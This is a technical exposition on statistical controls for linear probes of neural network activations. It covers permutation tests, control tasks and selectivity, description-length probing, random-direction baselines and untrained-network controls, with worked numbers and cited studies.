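Principal component analysis does not use the labels. If a researcher decides in advance to plot the first two components, Cover's theorem gives the probability that a line separates the two classes by chance. A line in the plane can produce 9,902 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings of 100 points in general position, so the probability for coin-flip labels is below one in 10²⁶. Clean separation in such a plot is therefore strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations, although the relation may come from the inputs or from a confound.

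The chance that a line separates random labels in a plane depends on the number of points. With 10 points, a line in a fixed plane can produce 92 of the 1,024 possible labellings, so it can separate coin-flip labels 9% of the time. Ten points have nine principal components, which form 36 pairs, each defining a plane. If these planes behaved independently, at least one would separate the labels in 97% of cases. A researcher who looks through all the pairs and publishes the best one has used the labels to choose the directions, even though PCA does not use them.

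With more points, a search rarely finds a projection that separates the labels perfectly, but it can still find weak patterns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper deliberately reproduces this mistake with a randomly initialised BERT language model. It correlates every principal component at every layer with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences and marks those correlations with *p* below 0.05. About one test in twenty would pass this threshold even if the labels were unrelated to the activations. According to the paper, none of these weak correlations would be expected to survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

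The next table compares the gaps that coin-flip labels produce for 100 points of noise in 4,096 dimensions. The third row assumes a search through 50 components at each of 24 layers, treated as 1,200 independent tests.

| Direction | Typical gap between class averages, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.2 |
| One principal component, fixed in advance | 0.2 |
| Best of 1,200 principal components | 0.7 |
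| Mean difference | 12.8 |
| Maximal data piling | 12.6, with no spread within the training classes |

For piling, the gap is measured in standard deviations of new points. Searching more than triples the gap, but fitting 4,096 weights to the labels makes it about sixty times as large. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of several standard deviations along a random direction or a fixed component. Random directions can also serve as a control for a direction chosen using the labels.

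Some methods use labels without appearing to. Between-group PCA applies PCA to the class averages, so it needs the class labels. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, a review of methods for measuring body shape, divides 100 women at random into two groups and compares them with 100 men. The two groups of women overlap completely in an ordinary PCA plot but separate slightly in between-group PCA. This separation shrinks when the method starts from four principal components instead of all the measurements. *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis in Statistical Models* finds spurious group differences with an equivalent method, and they shrink as the number of samples per group grows. In interpretability, PCA on the differences between paired true and false statements also uses labels if the false statement is always subtracted from the true one.

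### Plotting only new examples

The remedy is to choose the direction on one part of the data and plot only the other part, because a plot that mixes fitted and new examples will still show two clouds. Any choice the labels influenced, including the layer, the components and any penalty, has to be fixed before looking at the second part.

For 100 training examples in the two-class model with ‖μ‖ = 2, the training plot shows a gap of 13.4 standard deviations, compared with 12.8 for pure noise, so a reader could not tell the two plots apart. On new examples, the gap is 1.2 standard deviations for the real classes and zero for noise, by the same calculation that gave the held-out accuracy. A plot of new examples from the real classes looks much less impressive because the two clouds overlap heavily, but it does distinguish the classes from noise.

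*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) follows this procedure to test whether a single direction in Qwen3-0.6B separates reasoning problems from factual questions. The study uses 200 prompts of each kind, matched approximately for length, and takes the 1,024-coordinate activation at the last prompt token. Nabi computes the mean difference on the training folds of a cross-validation, subtracts the training average, and scores the held-out prompts along that direction.

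At the best of 28 layers, the projection classified 99.75% of held-out prompts correctly, as did a logistic-regression probe with all 1,024 weights. A probe trained on random labels scored 48.75%. Held-out scoring was essential because, with 400 examples and 1,024 equally variable coordinates, even coin-flip labels would produce a gap of 3.2 standard deviations in a plot of the fitted examples, and about 95% of them would fall on the correct side of the midpoint.

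Nabi chose the best layer by its held-out score, which biases the result upwards, but a score this close to 100% leaves no doubt that the two groups of prompts differ. A classifier that used only word counts reached 96%, so the direction could reflect vocabulary more than reasoning. Nabi therefore limits the conclusion to the task groups in the study. After further training by reinforcement learning, the model's mean-difference direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.453 with the original, although a new probe still separated the groups.

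A held-out set can include networks as well as examples. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, looked for small image deformations to which two groups of image classifiers respond differently. They chose the deformations on a discovery set and tested them only on images and networks not used to make that choice.

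## Shuffled-label controls: permutation tests and control tasks

A held-out accuracy, a wide margin or a gap in a projection is hard to interpret without knowing what the same procedure would produce from meaningless labels. To find out, researchers scramble the labels and rerun the procedure. They do this in two ways but often use the same name for both.

A permutation test shuffles the labels among the examples. This leaves no pattern that a probe could carry over to new data, so even a very flexible probe should score at chance on new examples. A control task gives each word a random label and uses that label for every occurrence of the word, so a probe can score well on new sentences by memorising words. A score at chance on a control task would mean that the probe had failed to memorise them.

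### How a permutation test works

The test has four steps.

1. Run the whole probing procedure with the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, leave the activations as they are, and run the whole procedure again.
3. Repeat step 2 *B* times, with a new shuffle each time.
4. Compute *p* = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real score) / (*B* + 1).

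If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is another random arrangement, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores. It ranks first with probability 1/(*B* + 1), and *p* is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling itself. Without it, 20 shuffles that all scored lower would give *p* = 0, which would wrongly imply that chance could never produce the result. The smallest possible *p* with 20 shuffles is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, and reaching 0.001 takes 999 shuffles. Belinda Phipson and Gordon Smyth argued for this correction in their 2010 paper *Permutation p-values should never be zero*. Running a thousand shuffles is usually practical for a linear probe because the network has to compute the activations only once.

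Shuffling also preserves the class sizes, unlike assigning labels by coin flip. If 70% of the statements in a dataset are true, a probe that always answers "true" is right 70% of the time, and scores on shuffled labels will centre on roughly 70%. These scores also reflect any unusual scoring rule, such as the ten guesses allowed in Nadaf's colour-naming task.

The test works with any score, but some scores cannot distinguish real labels from shuffled ones. With 400 examples in 4,096 dimensions, training accuracy is normally 100% under every shuffle, so *p* equals 1 however many shuffles we run. Held-out accuracy, the margin and the gap between the classes in a projection can all differ between real and shuffled labels. The direction-projection-permutation test of Wei, Lee and colleagues uses the gap. They find a direction, project the data onto it and measure the gap, then repeat all three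 steps with shuffled labels.

A weak relation between labels and activations can still give a small *p*. On 10,000 independent test examples, the accuracy of a guessing probe has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so 52% is four standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance. That would be convincing evidence that the labels and activations are related, but also evidence that the probe can barely predict the labels from the activations.

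### A chance-level score does not mean low capacity

A probe trained on random labels scores about 50% on new examples whether or not it can memorise its training set, although readers often take this score as proof that it can't. With 400 training examples, probes with 4,096 coordinates and with ten coordinates both score 50% on new examples, but the larger one fits the shuffled training labels perfectly and the smaller one fits only about 57% of them. Studies that make claims about capacity should therefore also report training accuracy on shuffled labels.

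Hong and Quan included a control of this kind in their study of vision-language models, in which they trained probes to distinguish activations computed from a real image from those computed from a black one. For three of the nine models, they took only the 1,000 activations from real images, randomly gave half of them one label and half the other, and trained the same type of probe. Accuracy on held-out examples averaged 48 to 49% across the layers of each model, and no layer exceeded 53%. With the real labels, accuracy was at least 99% at the best layer.

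This probe does have low capacity, but the 53% is not evidence of that. Hong and Quan first reduced the activations to 128 principal components, so each random-label probe had 129 weights to fit 800 training examples. By Cover's count, the chance of a perfect fit was below one in 10⁸⁰. A least-squares probe of this size would fit roughly two thirds of the random training labels. Their main experiment used the same reduction and had 1,600 training examples in each fold, so the relevant ratio is 12.5 examples per coordinate, not the 0.20 or 0.39 calculated from the models' full widths.

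Hong and Quan used a single random labelling, so the permutation formula could not give a *p* below 0.5 for any one model. The 104 layers do not count as 104 shuffles, because they all received the same labels. The shared labels may also be why all three averages are slightly below 50%. Having only one shuffle hardly matters here, because a guessing probe's accuracy on 2,000 activations has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and 99% is more than 40 standard deviations above chance.

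The control is less effective against the objection that prompted it. Hong and Quan wanted to rule out that a probe can separate any two input distributions in a model's activations. Random labels split one distribution into two samples, so no probe can beat chance on new examples, even if it can separate every real difference between inputs. A better test would split the ordinary images by a real but irrelevant property, such as brightness, and check how well the probe separates the two groups.

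### Shuffled labels in a retrieval study

A second example is from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents retrieved by a search. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained probes to predict whether five retrieved documents contained one answer, no answer or two conflicting answers. They built one case of each kind from each of 2,391 questions, 7,173 in total, and trained logistic regression on the activation at the prompt's last token.

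Across 16 models, the probes classified between 69% and 91% of the test cases correctly. Huq and colleagues repeated the training with shuffled labels for 13 of these models, and accuracy fell to between 32.6% and 34.1%, with an average of 33.2%. Guessing among three equally common classes gives an expected accuracy of 33.3%. The standard deviation of that accuracy would be 1.2 percentage points on 1,435 independent test cases, close to the 1.3 that Huq and colleagues report. The weakest probe, at 69%, is nearly 30 standard deviations above chance.

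Huq and colleagues conclude that the probes depend on meaningful labels and do not simply separate arbitrary classes. That is correct for new cases but not for the training data. One of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, has activations of width 4,096, and the probes had about 5,000 training cases. With so few cases per coordinate, hyperplanes could separate nearly any division of the training cases into three classes if the activations are in general position. The shuffled-label result shows only that such a fit does not generalize to new cases.

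The result justifies the claim that the activations are related to the state of the evidence. It does not show which property of the prompts is responsible, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every property at once, including any confound. Huq and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier on word frequencies alone. It reached only 35.6%, so simple differences in vocabulary are an unlikely explanation.

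### The search for a layer belongs inside the shuffle

Step 2 of the test requires repeating the whole procedure, and researchers most often break this rule when they choose a layer. Suppose someone fits a probe at each of 32 layers, picks the layer with the highest test accuracy, and runs shuffles only at that layer. The real score is then the best of 32, while each shuffled score comes from just one layer.

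For a balanced test set of 20 examples, the next table gives the probability that guessing reaches each score at one layer fixed in advance, and at the best of 32 layers if the layers behaved independently.

| Correct answers out of 20 | One fixed layer | Best of 32 independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| at least 14 | 5.8% | 85% |
| at least 15 | 2.1% | 49% |
| at least 16 | 0.6% | 17% |
| at least 17 | 0.1% | 4% |

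A score of 14 would be nearly significant at a layer fixed in advance, but about 85% of searches across layers would find a score at least that high in pure noise. After a search, a score must be 17 or more to be significant at the 5% level.

The remedy is to run the full search for every shuffle, record the best score each time, and compare the best score on the real labels with those scores. This is also more accurate than a correction that assumes 32 independent tests. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a search over 32 of them amounts to fewer than 32 independent attempts. The shuffles account for this automatically because they use the same activations. The same rule applies to every other choice that depends on the labels, such as the penalty strength, token position or subset of examples.

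Huq and colleagues avoided the problem another way, by choosing the layer by its accuracy on a validation set of 10% of the questions and using the test set only afterwards. The test score therefore has no selection bias, so a researcher can treat the layer as fixed when calculating *p* on the test set.

The effect of selection shrinks as the test set grows. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at every layer of two large reasoning models to predict the model's final answer before it finished reasoning, and reported the best layer. Their probes pool activations over many tokens because ordinary linear probes stayed near chance. They tested on 528 multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge benchmark and 157 from a harder, graduate-level one.

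On 157 questions with four options each, random guessing scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The best of 36 independent guessers would typically score about 32%. The best of 36 layers would score somewhat less, because the layers are related. On the general-knowledge questions, the probes were already highly accurate at the start of the reasoning, so picking the best layer cannot explain the result. On the harder questions, accuracy started near chance, so picking the best layer could be enough to produce a lead of a few points.

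### Examples that belong together

The permutation test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that if they were unrelated to the activations, every arrangement the shuffle can produce would be as likely as the real one. Groups of related examples often violate this assumption.

A dataset might contain 50 statements, each written in eight templates, for 400 activations in total. All eight versions of a statement have the same label. A researcher holds out ten statements, or 80 activations, and the probe classifies 56 of them (70%) correctly. If the eight versions have such similar activations that the probe always predicts the same label for them, it has made only ten separate predictions, seven of them correct. Random guessing would get at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time.

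If the researcher shuffles the 400 labels individually, different versions of one statement receive different labels, and the number of correct test answers varies like the number of heads in 80 separate coin flips. A score of 56 or more then has a probability of about 0.0002. Shuffling this way underestimates how much scores vary by chance, so an ordinary result looks like overwhelming evidence.

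To avoid this, we shuffle labels between whole statements, so that all eight versions of a statement share a label. The number of possible arrangements then depends on the number of statements. With only ten statements, five in each class, there are 252 arrangements, so *p* cannot fall below 1/252, or about 0.004, even if we try them all.

Other designs need different shuffles. In the retrieval study, each question has exactly one case of each of the three classes, so the labels should be shuffled within each question. Huq and colleagues do not state whether they did this or shuffled across the whole dataset. The choice affects how much the shuffled scores vary. A probe that gave the same answer to all three cases of a question would be right exactly once per question if labels were shuffled within questions, but its score would vary if labels could move between questions. Both methods lead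 to the same conclusion here because the real scores are at least 69%.

Sequences raise a further difficulty, because position alone can predict a label. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) probed small networks trained on strings of brackets. The label at each position was the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10. Every string starts and ends with no open brackets, so some counts are much more common at some positions than at others. Position alone predicted 24.2% of the labels correctly, compared with 9.1% for guessing evenly among the 11 values.

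Jiang therefore kept each string's label sequence intact and shuffled the sequences among the strings. This preserved the relation between depth and position but broke the relation between depth and the brackets in a particular string. Probes trained on the shuffled sequences averaged between 24.2% and 24.3%, which is what position alone would give, while probes trained on the real labels reached 100%. Shuffling the labels individually would have removed the position information from the control, so a probe that used only position would have beaten the shuffled score and appeared to decode depth.

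Jiang calls this control "selectivity", after a measure from the literature on control tasks, but it is a permutation test. Each shuffled sequence belongs to only one string, so a probe can't memorise anything that would help on new strings.

### Control tasks and memorised words

The term "control task" comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. At the time, many studies trained probes to predict grammatical properties from ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. The probes were very accurate, but they had so much training data that they might have learned the grammar themselves, using the vectors only to identify the words.

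Hewitt and Liang built a control for this by drawing a random label for every word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew it from the 45 tags of the real task, in proportion to how often each tag occurs. They then gave every token, meaning each occurrence of a word, the label of its type. If "dog" drew the tag for a past-tense verb, it had that tag in every sentence, in both training and testing.

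Hewitt and Liang assigned these labels to words at random, so the language model cannot have learned to encode them in its vectors. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word each vector belongs to and memorizing that word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences of newspaper text and measured accuracy on separate sentences. The table gives the results for ELMo's first layer. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small neural network, here with one or two hidden layers. The restricted linear probe uses a weight matrix of rank 10, and the restricted MLPs have 10 units per hidden layer, compared with 1,000 in the standard MLPs.

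| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, restricted | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, restricted | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The probes all score about 97% on the real task but differ clearly on the control task. The standard MLP with one hidden layer scores a tenth of a percentage point higher than the linear probe on parts of speech, but it can memorise far more words. Its high score is therefore weaker evidence that the vectors themselves are organised by part of speech.

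Dropout, which restrains a network by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, slightly lowered the selectivity of both MLPs. Smaller hidden layers and suitable penalties on large weights worked much better. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, since a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a vocabulary.

### Why random labels can succeed on new sentences

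A probe can score 92.8% on random labels here, even though accuracy on new examples falls to chance with shuffled labels, because each word keeps the same random label wherever it appears. Most words in a new sentence have already appeared in the training sentences with their labels. Hewitt and Liang point out that the highest possible score is the share of test tokens whose type occurs in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If 95% of the tokens are familiar and guessing succeeds on 10% of the others, the limit is 95.5%.

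Cover's theorem helps to explain why the linear probe stays well below the limit. If every occurrence of a word had the same activation, each word type would count as a single point, however often it appeared. With two possible labels, a linear probe on one of ELMo's 1,024-coordinate layers could then memorise arbitrary labels for about 2,050 word types, far fewer than newspaper text contains. It could still get most tokens right, because a couple of thousand common words make up most of any English text. The real situation is more complicated, with 45 labels and activations that vary with context.

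This also means that a control task needs something that recurs across examples. If each true or false sentence in a dataset appears only once, giving every sentence a fixed random label would just be a permutation test, and accuracy on new sentences would be at chance. A researcher could still assign random labels by something the sentences share, such as the city they describe. Every statement about Paris could receive one random label and every statement about Lagos another. The score would then measure how well a probe can use the city's identity, provided that statements about the same city appear in both training and testing.

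### How to read a selectivity score

The linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on the control task means that it could memorise enough words to do that well on a task with no other solution. Selectivity compares this accuracy with the probe's part-of-speech accuracy, but it does not measure how much of the part-of-speech accuracy, if any, came from memorisation.

Selectivity can change how we interpret a comparison of ELMo's two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), because its control accuracy was about six points lower there. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer because they can identify individual words more easily there, not because it represents parts of speech better. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

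The errors of the two kinds of probe provide some further evidence. The MLP often labelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, where the annotators had tagged them as singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. From inspecting the errors, Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLP detected the plural form and the proper noun separately and combined them itself, so its answer reflected a distinction that was not in the vectors.

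Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control, they randomly assigned every word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. Three simple rules are easier to memorise than 45 tags, and real grammatical dependencies are harder to find than parts of speech, so the negative value does not mean that ELMo contains no grammar. Selectivity can only be compared safely between probes or layers on the same pair of tasks.

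### Is memorising a fault?

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues attacked the reasoning behind selectivity in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a property *T* and a representation *R*, which is the amount by which knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*. A probe gives a lower bound:

I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − (the probe's average loss on new examples),

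where H(*T*) is the entropy of the property, its uncertainty before we look at the representation. The lower the loss, the closer the bound comes to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex it is. On this view, choosing a weaker probe because it memorises less only makes the estimate worse.

They add that a representation cannot contain more information than the input, as Alain and Bengio had noted for images. If the sentence can be recovered from the representation, the two contain the same amount of information. In place of control tasks, they propose control functions, which reduce the representation to something simpler, such as a vector that depends on the word but not its context. Comparing the full representation with this vector measures how much the context contributes.

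The argument about information is sound, but by this measure the raw text is as good a representation as any layer of any network. Many researchers want to know how easily a simple classifier can use the information. A claim that a network has organised its activations by part of speech is about this ease of use, so it makes sense to limit the classifier when testing it. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe was only 0.1 points less accurate than the MLP.

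Pimentel and colleagues are right that it is not in itself a mistake for a probe to use word identity. Giving each English word its most common tag is correct about nine times in ten, so a good part-of-speech probe should use word identity. A low selectivity score is a reason to look for a baseline that uses only word identity, and a control function provides one.

### Description length

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a different solution in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, rather than the probe's final accuracy. Unlike accuracy, the number of bits also reflects how hard it is for the probe to learn the labels.

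One version, called online coding, works in blocks. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any help, at a cost of log₂ *K* bits per label for *K* classes. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, where each label costs

−log₂(the probability that the probe gave to the correct label).

Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process continues until the last block.

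Sending 1,000 labels from two equally common classes takes 1,000 bits without a probe. Suppose the first 100 labels take 100 bits. The probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next 300 labels and 0.95 for each of the last 600. These two blocks take about 97 and 44 bits, for a total of 241. With shuffled labels, no probe can predict the next block, so the total stays at about 1,000 bits, or rises if the probe is overconfident.

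The method separates real tasks from control tasks even when a probe eventually does well on both. In a control task, the earlier data don't help predict the label of a new word, so the label of each new word type takes many bits to encode. A part-of-speech probe can use regularities that also hold for new words. When Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, the control labels had much longer codes than the real ones, and the results depended less on the probe's settings than accuracy did.

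Description length depends on the type of probe, the size of the blocks and the amount of data, and no natural threshold separates a structured representation from an unstructured one. A researcher who reports 241 bits therefore needs a baseline, and the code length for shuffled labels or for a control task is an obvious choice. The method mainly replaces accuracy as the score, and controls remain useful.

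### Random directions

A third kind of control randomises the direction instead of the labels. The researcher finds a direction with the real labels, measures some effect along it, and compares this with the effect along random directions. This tests whether the chosen direction is unusual among directions in the same activations, but not whether the labels are related to the activations at all.

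Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani ran both kinds of control on their image deformations. The deformations change the input images, so they are not linear probes, but the comparison works the same way. On held-out images, the selected deformations separated the two groups of classifiers by 1.10 on the study's scale. Deformations from a random contrast reached 0.43, those chosen for the combined sensitivity of both groups reached 0.31, and those found with permuted labels reached 0.03.

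Permuting the labels probably gives a lower separation than a random deformation (0.03 against 0.43) because it removes the contrast between the groups, while a random deformation still acts on groups that really differ. If Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani had reported only the permuted-label control, a separation of 0.43 would have looked like a discovery, although an arbitrary deformation can produce it. Choosing the deformations well accounts for the rise from 0.43 to 1.10. The selected deformations beat all three controls in each of ten splits of the data, which gives *p* = 1/1,024, the lowest value a one-sided test on ten pairs can produce.

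Activations behave the same way when two classes differ greatly. Suppose nearly all the variation within the classes lies in 100 directions with standard deviation 1, and the class averages lie 20 units apart within those directions. Along a random direction, the two classes are typically about two standard deviations apart, so most random directions separate them fairly well. Good scores for random directions therefore don't show that the separation is an accident, but they do mean that a researcher cannot single out one direction as the network's representation of the concept just because it separates the classes.

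Random directions are also a common baseline for experiments that delete a direction from the activations while the network runs. Jiang compared the damage from deleting a probe's direction with the damage from deleting each of 500 random ones, using the same formula for *p* as in a permutation test. A plain random direction is often too weak a baseline, because deleting a direction along which the activations vary little has little effect. In most of Jiang's cases, the activations varied tens of times more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Jiang therefore also drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. Deleting one of these reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 0.4%.

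A control that deletes random directions also has to delete as many as the experiment does. In one experiment, Jiang fitted a probe, deleted its direction, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this up to 256 times in a layer with 768 coordinates. For the language model Pythia-160M, fine-tuned to track bracket depth, deleting these directions removed 92% of the accuracy above chance. On a second task, tracking whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, it removed 71%. Deleting equally many random directions removed 42% on the bracket task but only 2% on the bit task. The comparison with random directions therefore gives stronger evidence that the bit task depends on the directions the probes found, even though the raw loss was larger on the bracket task.

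## Untrained-network controls: what random weights already make separable

Suppose a probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews from a network's activations with 70% accuracy on new reviews, while the same procedure scores 50% on shuffled labels. The difference shows that the activations are related to sentiment, but they may have been related before training. Reviews that contain the word "awful" tend to be negative, and a probe can use this tendency if the network gives "awful" its own vector, even if that vector is random.

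An untrained-network control keeps the labels but replaces some or all of the network's weights with random ones. The researcher runs the same inputs through this network, then fits and tests a new probe by the same procedure. The difference between the two probes' held-out scores estimates how much training has improved what a linear probe can read. Shuffling the labels can't show this, because it breaks the link between labels and inputs, which a probe on an untrained network also depends on.

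### What a random layer preserves

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a nonlinear function. If the matrix has *m* rows and its entries are independent normal variables with variance 1/*m*, the multiplication alone scales the squared distance between two inputs by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/*m*). For *m* = 4,096, the standard deviation is 2.2%, or about 1.1% for the distance itself. Among the 79,800 pairs in a dataset of 400 inputs, even the worst-preserved distance typically changes by only about 5%. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is the general form of this result.

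Two classes that form well-separated clouds at the input therefore also form separate clouds at the output. If *m* is at least the number of input coordinates, then with probability 1 the matrix loses no information, so a linear probe on the output can reproduce any linear probe on the input.

Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a wide random ReLU layer without biases, two inputs at an angle with cosine *c* produce activations at an angle with cosine close to

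*c*′ = [√(1 − *c*²) + *c*(π − arccos *c*)] / π.

This rises with *c*, so pairs of inputs that were more alike stay more alike. But the angles between inputs shrink. Perpendicular inputs end up with a cosine of 0.32, and opposite inputs with a cosine of 0.

In a language model with random weights, the embedding table still gives each token the same vector every time it appears. The average of these vectors over a review is a random linear function of the review's word counts, so a linear probe on the average is a word-count classifier. It can learn that "awful" goes with negative labels and apply this to new reviews. Random attention layers mix the vectors of different tokens, so the activation at one word also contains some information about the words around it.

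### XOR from a few random units

A random layer can also make a property linearly separable that was not separable at its input. The section on Cover's theorem showed that no line can separate the corners of a square under XOR labels. Put the corners at (±1, ±1) and label a corner plus when its coordinates agree. Then add one ReLU unit with arbitrary weights, say 0.9 and 0.4.

| Corner (*x*₁, *x*₂) | XOR label | 0.9*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂ | Output *h* after ReLU |
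|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | plus | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| (1, −1) | minus | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | minus | −0.5 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | plus | −1.3 | 0 |

The score *h* − 0.45*x*₁ − 0.2*x*₂ − 0.45 is +0.2 at both plus corners and −0.2 at both minus corners. It is linear in *h*, *x*₁ and *x*₂, so a linear probe can compute it. One random unit is enough because the probe still has the original coordinates. That assumption is realistic for transformers, where each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it.

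Almost any other weights would have worked. A linear score always has the same total over the plus corners as over the minus corners. But for a ReLU unit with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the two totals differ by 2 min(|*w*₁|, |*w*₂|), which is zero only if one of the weights is zero.

Without the original coordinates, the probe needs a few more units. Each unit of this kind is nonzero at two neighbouring corners of the square and zero at the other two. This gives four possible patterns, which are equally likely if the weights are independent draws from one normal distribution. If all the units share a pattern, they are all zero at the same two corners, and no probe can separate those corners even though their XOR labels differ. Otherwise, a probe on three or more units can produce all 16 labellings. With *m* such units, the chance that they don't all share a pattern is 1 − 4^(1−*m*), which is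 94% for three units and 99.6% for five.

If a dataset consists of many points clustered tightly around the four corners, each held-out point lands near training points from the same corner. A probe on the untrained layer therefore also scores far above chance on held-out data, while a shuffled-label control falls to 50%.

The effect is much weaker when the two features account for little of the input variance. For small *c*, the cosine formula above is approximately 1/π + *c*/2 + *c*²/(2π). If each feature makes up a share *r* of the variance, the features appear in the linear term with weight *r*/2, and their XOR appears in the squared term with weight *r*²/π. The direction that separates the XOR classes therefore has about 2*r*/π times the variance of either feature's direction. For *r* = 1%, the ratio is about 0.6%, and a probe with limited data can easily miss a signal that small amid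 the other variation.

Samuel Marks's post on XORs of arbitrary features tested whether probes can recover such combinations from trained language models. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, some of which contained the word "not", and ran them through LLaMA-2-13B. The probes were trained to predict the XOR of the name and the negation, which has no obvious use for predicting text. They did so almost perfectly on held-out statements, using the trained model's activations.

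Marks then scrambled the entries within each weight matrix. Probes could still read the name and the negation, but they reached at most 75% accuracy on the XOR of the two. A probe can reach 75% without an XOR feature by detecting whether a sentence contains either Alice or a negation, which gives the right answer for three of the four combinations. Random nonlinearity therefore did not explain the result in the trained model. We would expect this from the variance calculation, because the name and the negation are minor features of a sentence.

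### Which weights to randomise

Researchers can randomise different parts of a network, and each choice changes the question.

| What is random | What the comparison keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, including embeddings | The architecture and the input | Does training add anything? |
| The transformer blocks | Trained token embeddings | Do the trained blocks add anything to the embeddings? |
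| One block | All other trained weights | How much does training of this block matter? |
| Nothing, but the weights come from an earlier checkpoint | Training up to that point | When does the property become readable? |

Suppose a probe predicts the latitude of cities from their names. With random embeddings, the tokens for Oslo and Bergen have unrelated vectors, so training the probe on Oslo doesn't help it predict Bergen's latitude. In a trained model, the two vectors are likely to be similar because the names occur in similar texts. A probe on a network with trained embeddings and random blocks can therefore do well on new cities where a probe on a completely random network would fail. If the trained network outperforms the completely random one but not the one with trained embeddings, the relevant learning may all be in its embedding table.

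Researchers also commonly randomise the weights in one of two ways. They either draw new weights from the distribution used to initialise the network or, as Marks did, scramble the trained weights within each matrix. Scrambling keeps the weights' typical size but destroys their arrangement.

Each random network needs its own probe. A probe fitted to the trained network would fail on a random one simply because the same information lies in different directions. As in a permutation test, any search over layers or penalties has to be repeated for each random network, and the same formula gives a *p*-value. The extra compute is modest, because the random networks need no training.

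### Untrained sentence encoders in 2018

The idea that a random network can be useful is older than probing. In reservoir computing, researchers keep a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only a simple readout, for tasks such as speech recognition and time-series prediction. A probe on an untrained network is also a simple readout trained on the activations of a network with fixed random weights.

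*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) includes untrained networks in a large comparison of sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector. Its ten tasks have 100,000 training sentences each and include recognising the tense of the main verb, finding which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, and detecting whether two neighbouring words have swapped places. The untrained encoders have random weights but receive word vectors from a separate, trained model, so they match the design that keeps trained embeddings. Conneau and colleagues describe them as random projections of those word vectors.

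Some of these tasks are easier than their names suggest. In 95.2% of the tense task's test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most verbs in the sentence, so a probe could succeed without finding the main verb. An average of the word vectors did very well on this task but was at chance at detecting swapped words, because an average does not depend on word order.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, report that untrained models in that comparison outperformed many trained ones on several tasks, including word content. Their own study examined why, using LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that process a sentence word by word and keep a memory of earlier words. They trained LSTMs on language modelling, translation and two other objectives, and used an untrained one as a baseline. They then used a classifier to predict two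 kinds of grammatical label from the activation at each word: 45 part-of-speech tags, and 1,327 "supertags" that describe how a word combines with others in the sentence.

When Zhang and Bowman trained the classifier on all of the roughly 50,000 labelled sentences, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. When they used just 1% of the sentences, the best trained network lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. The untrained network lost much more, falling below every trained network and even below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. That baseline scored 62.3% on supertags with the same amount of data.

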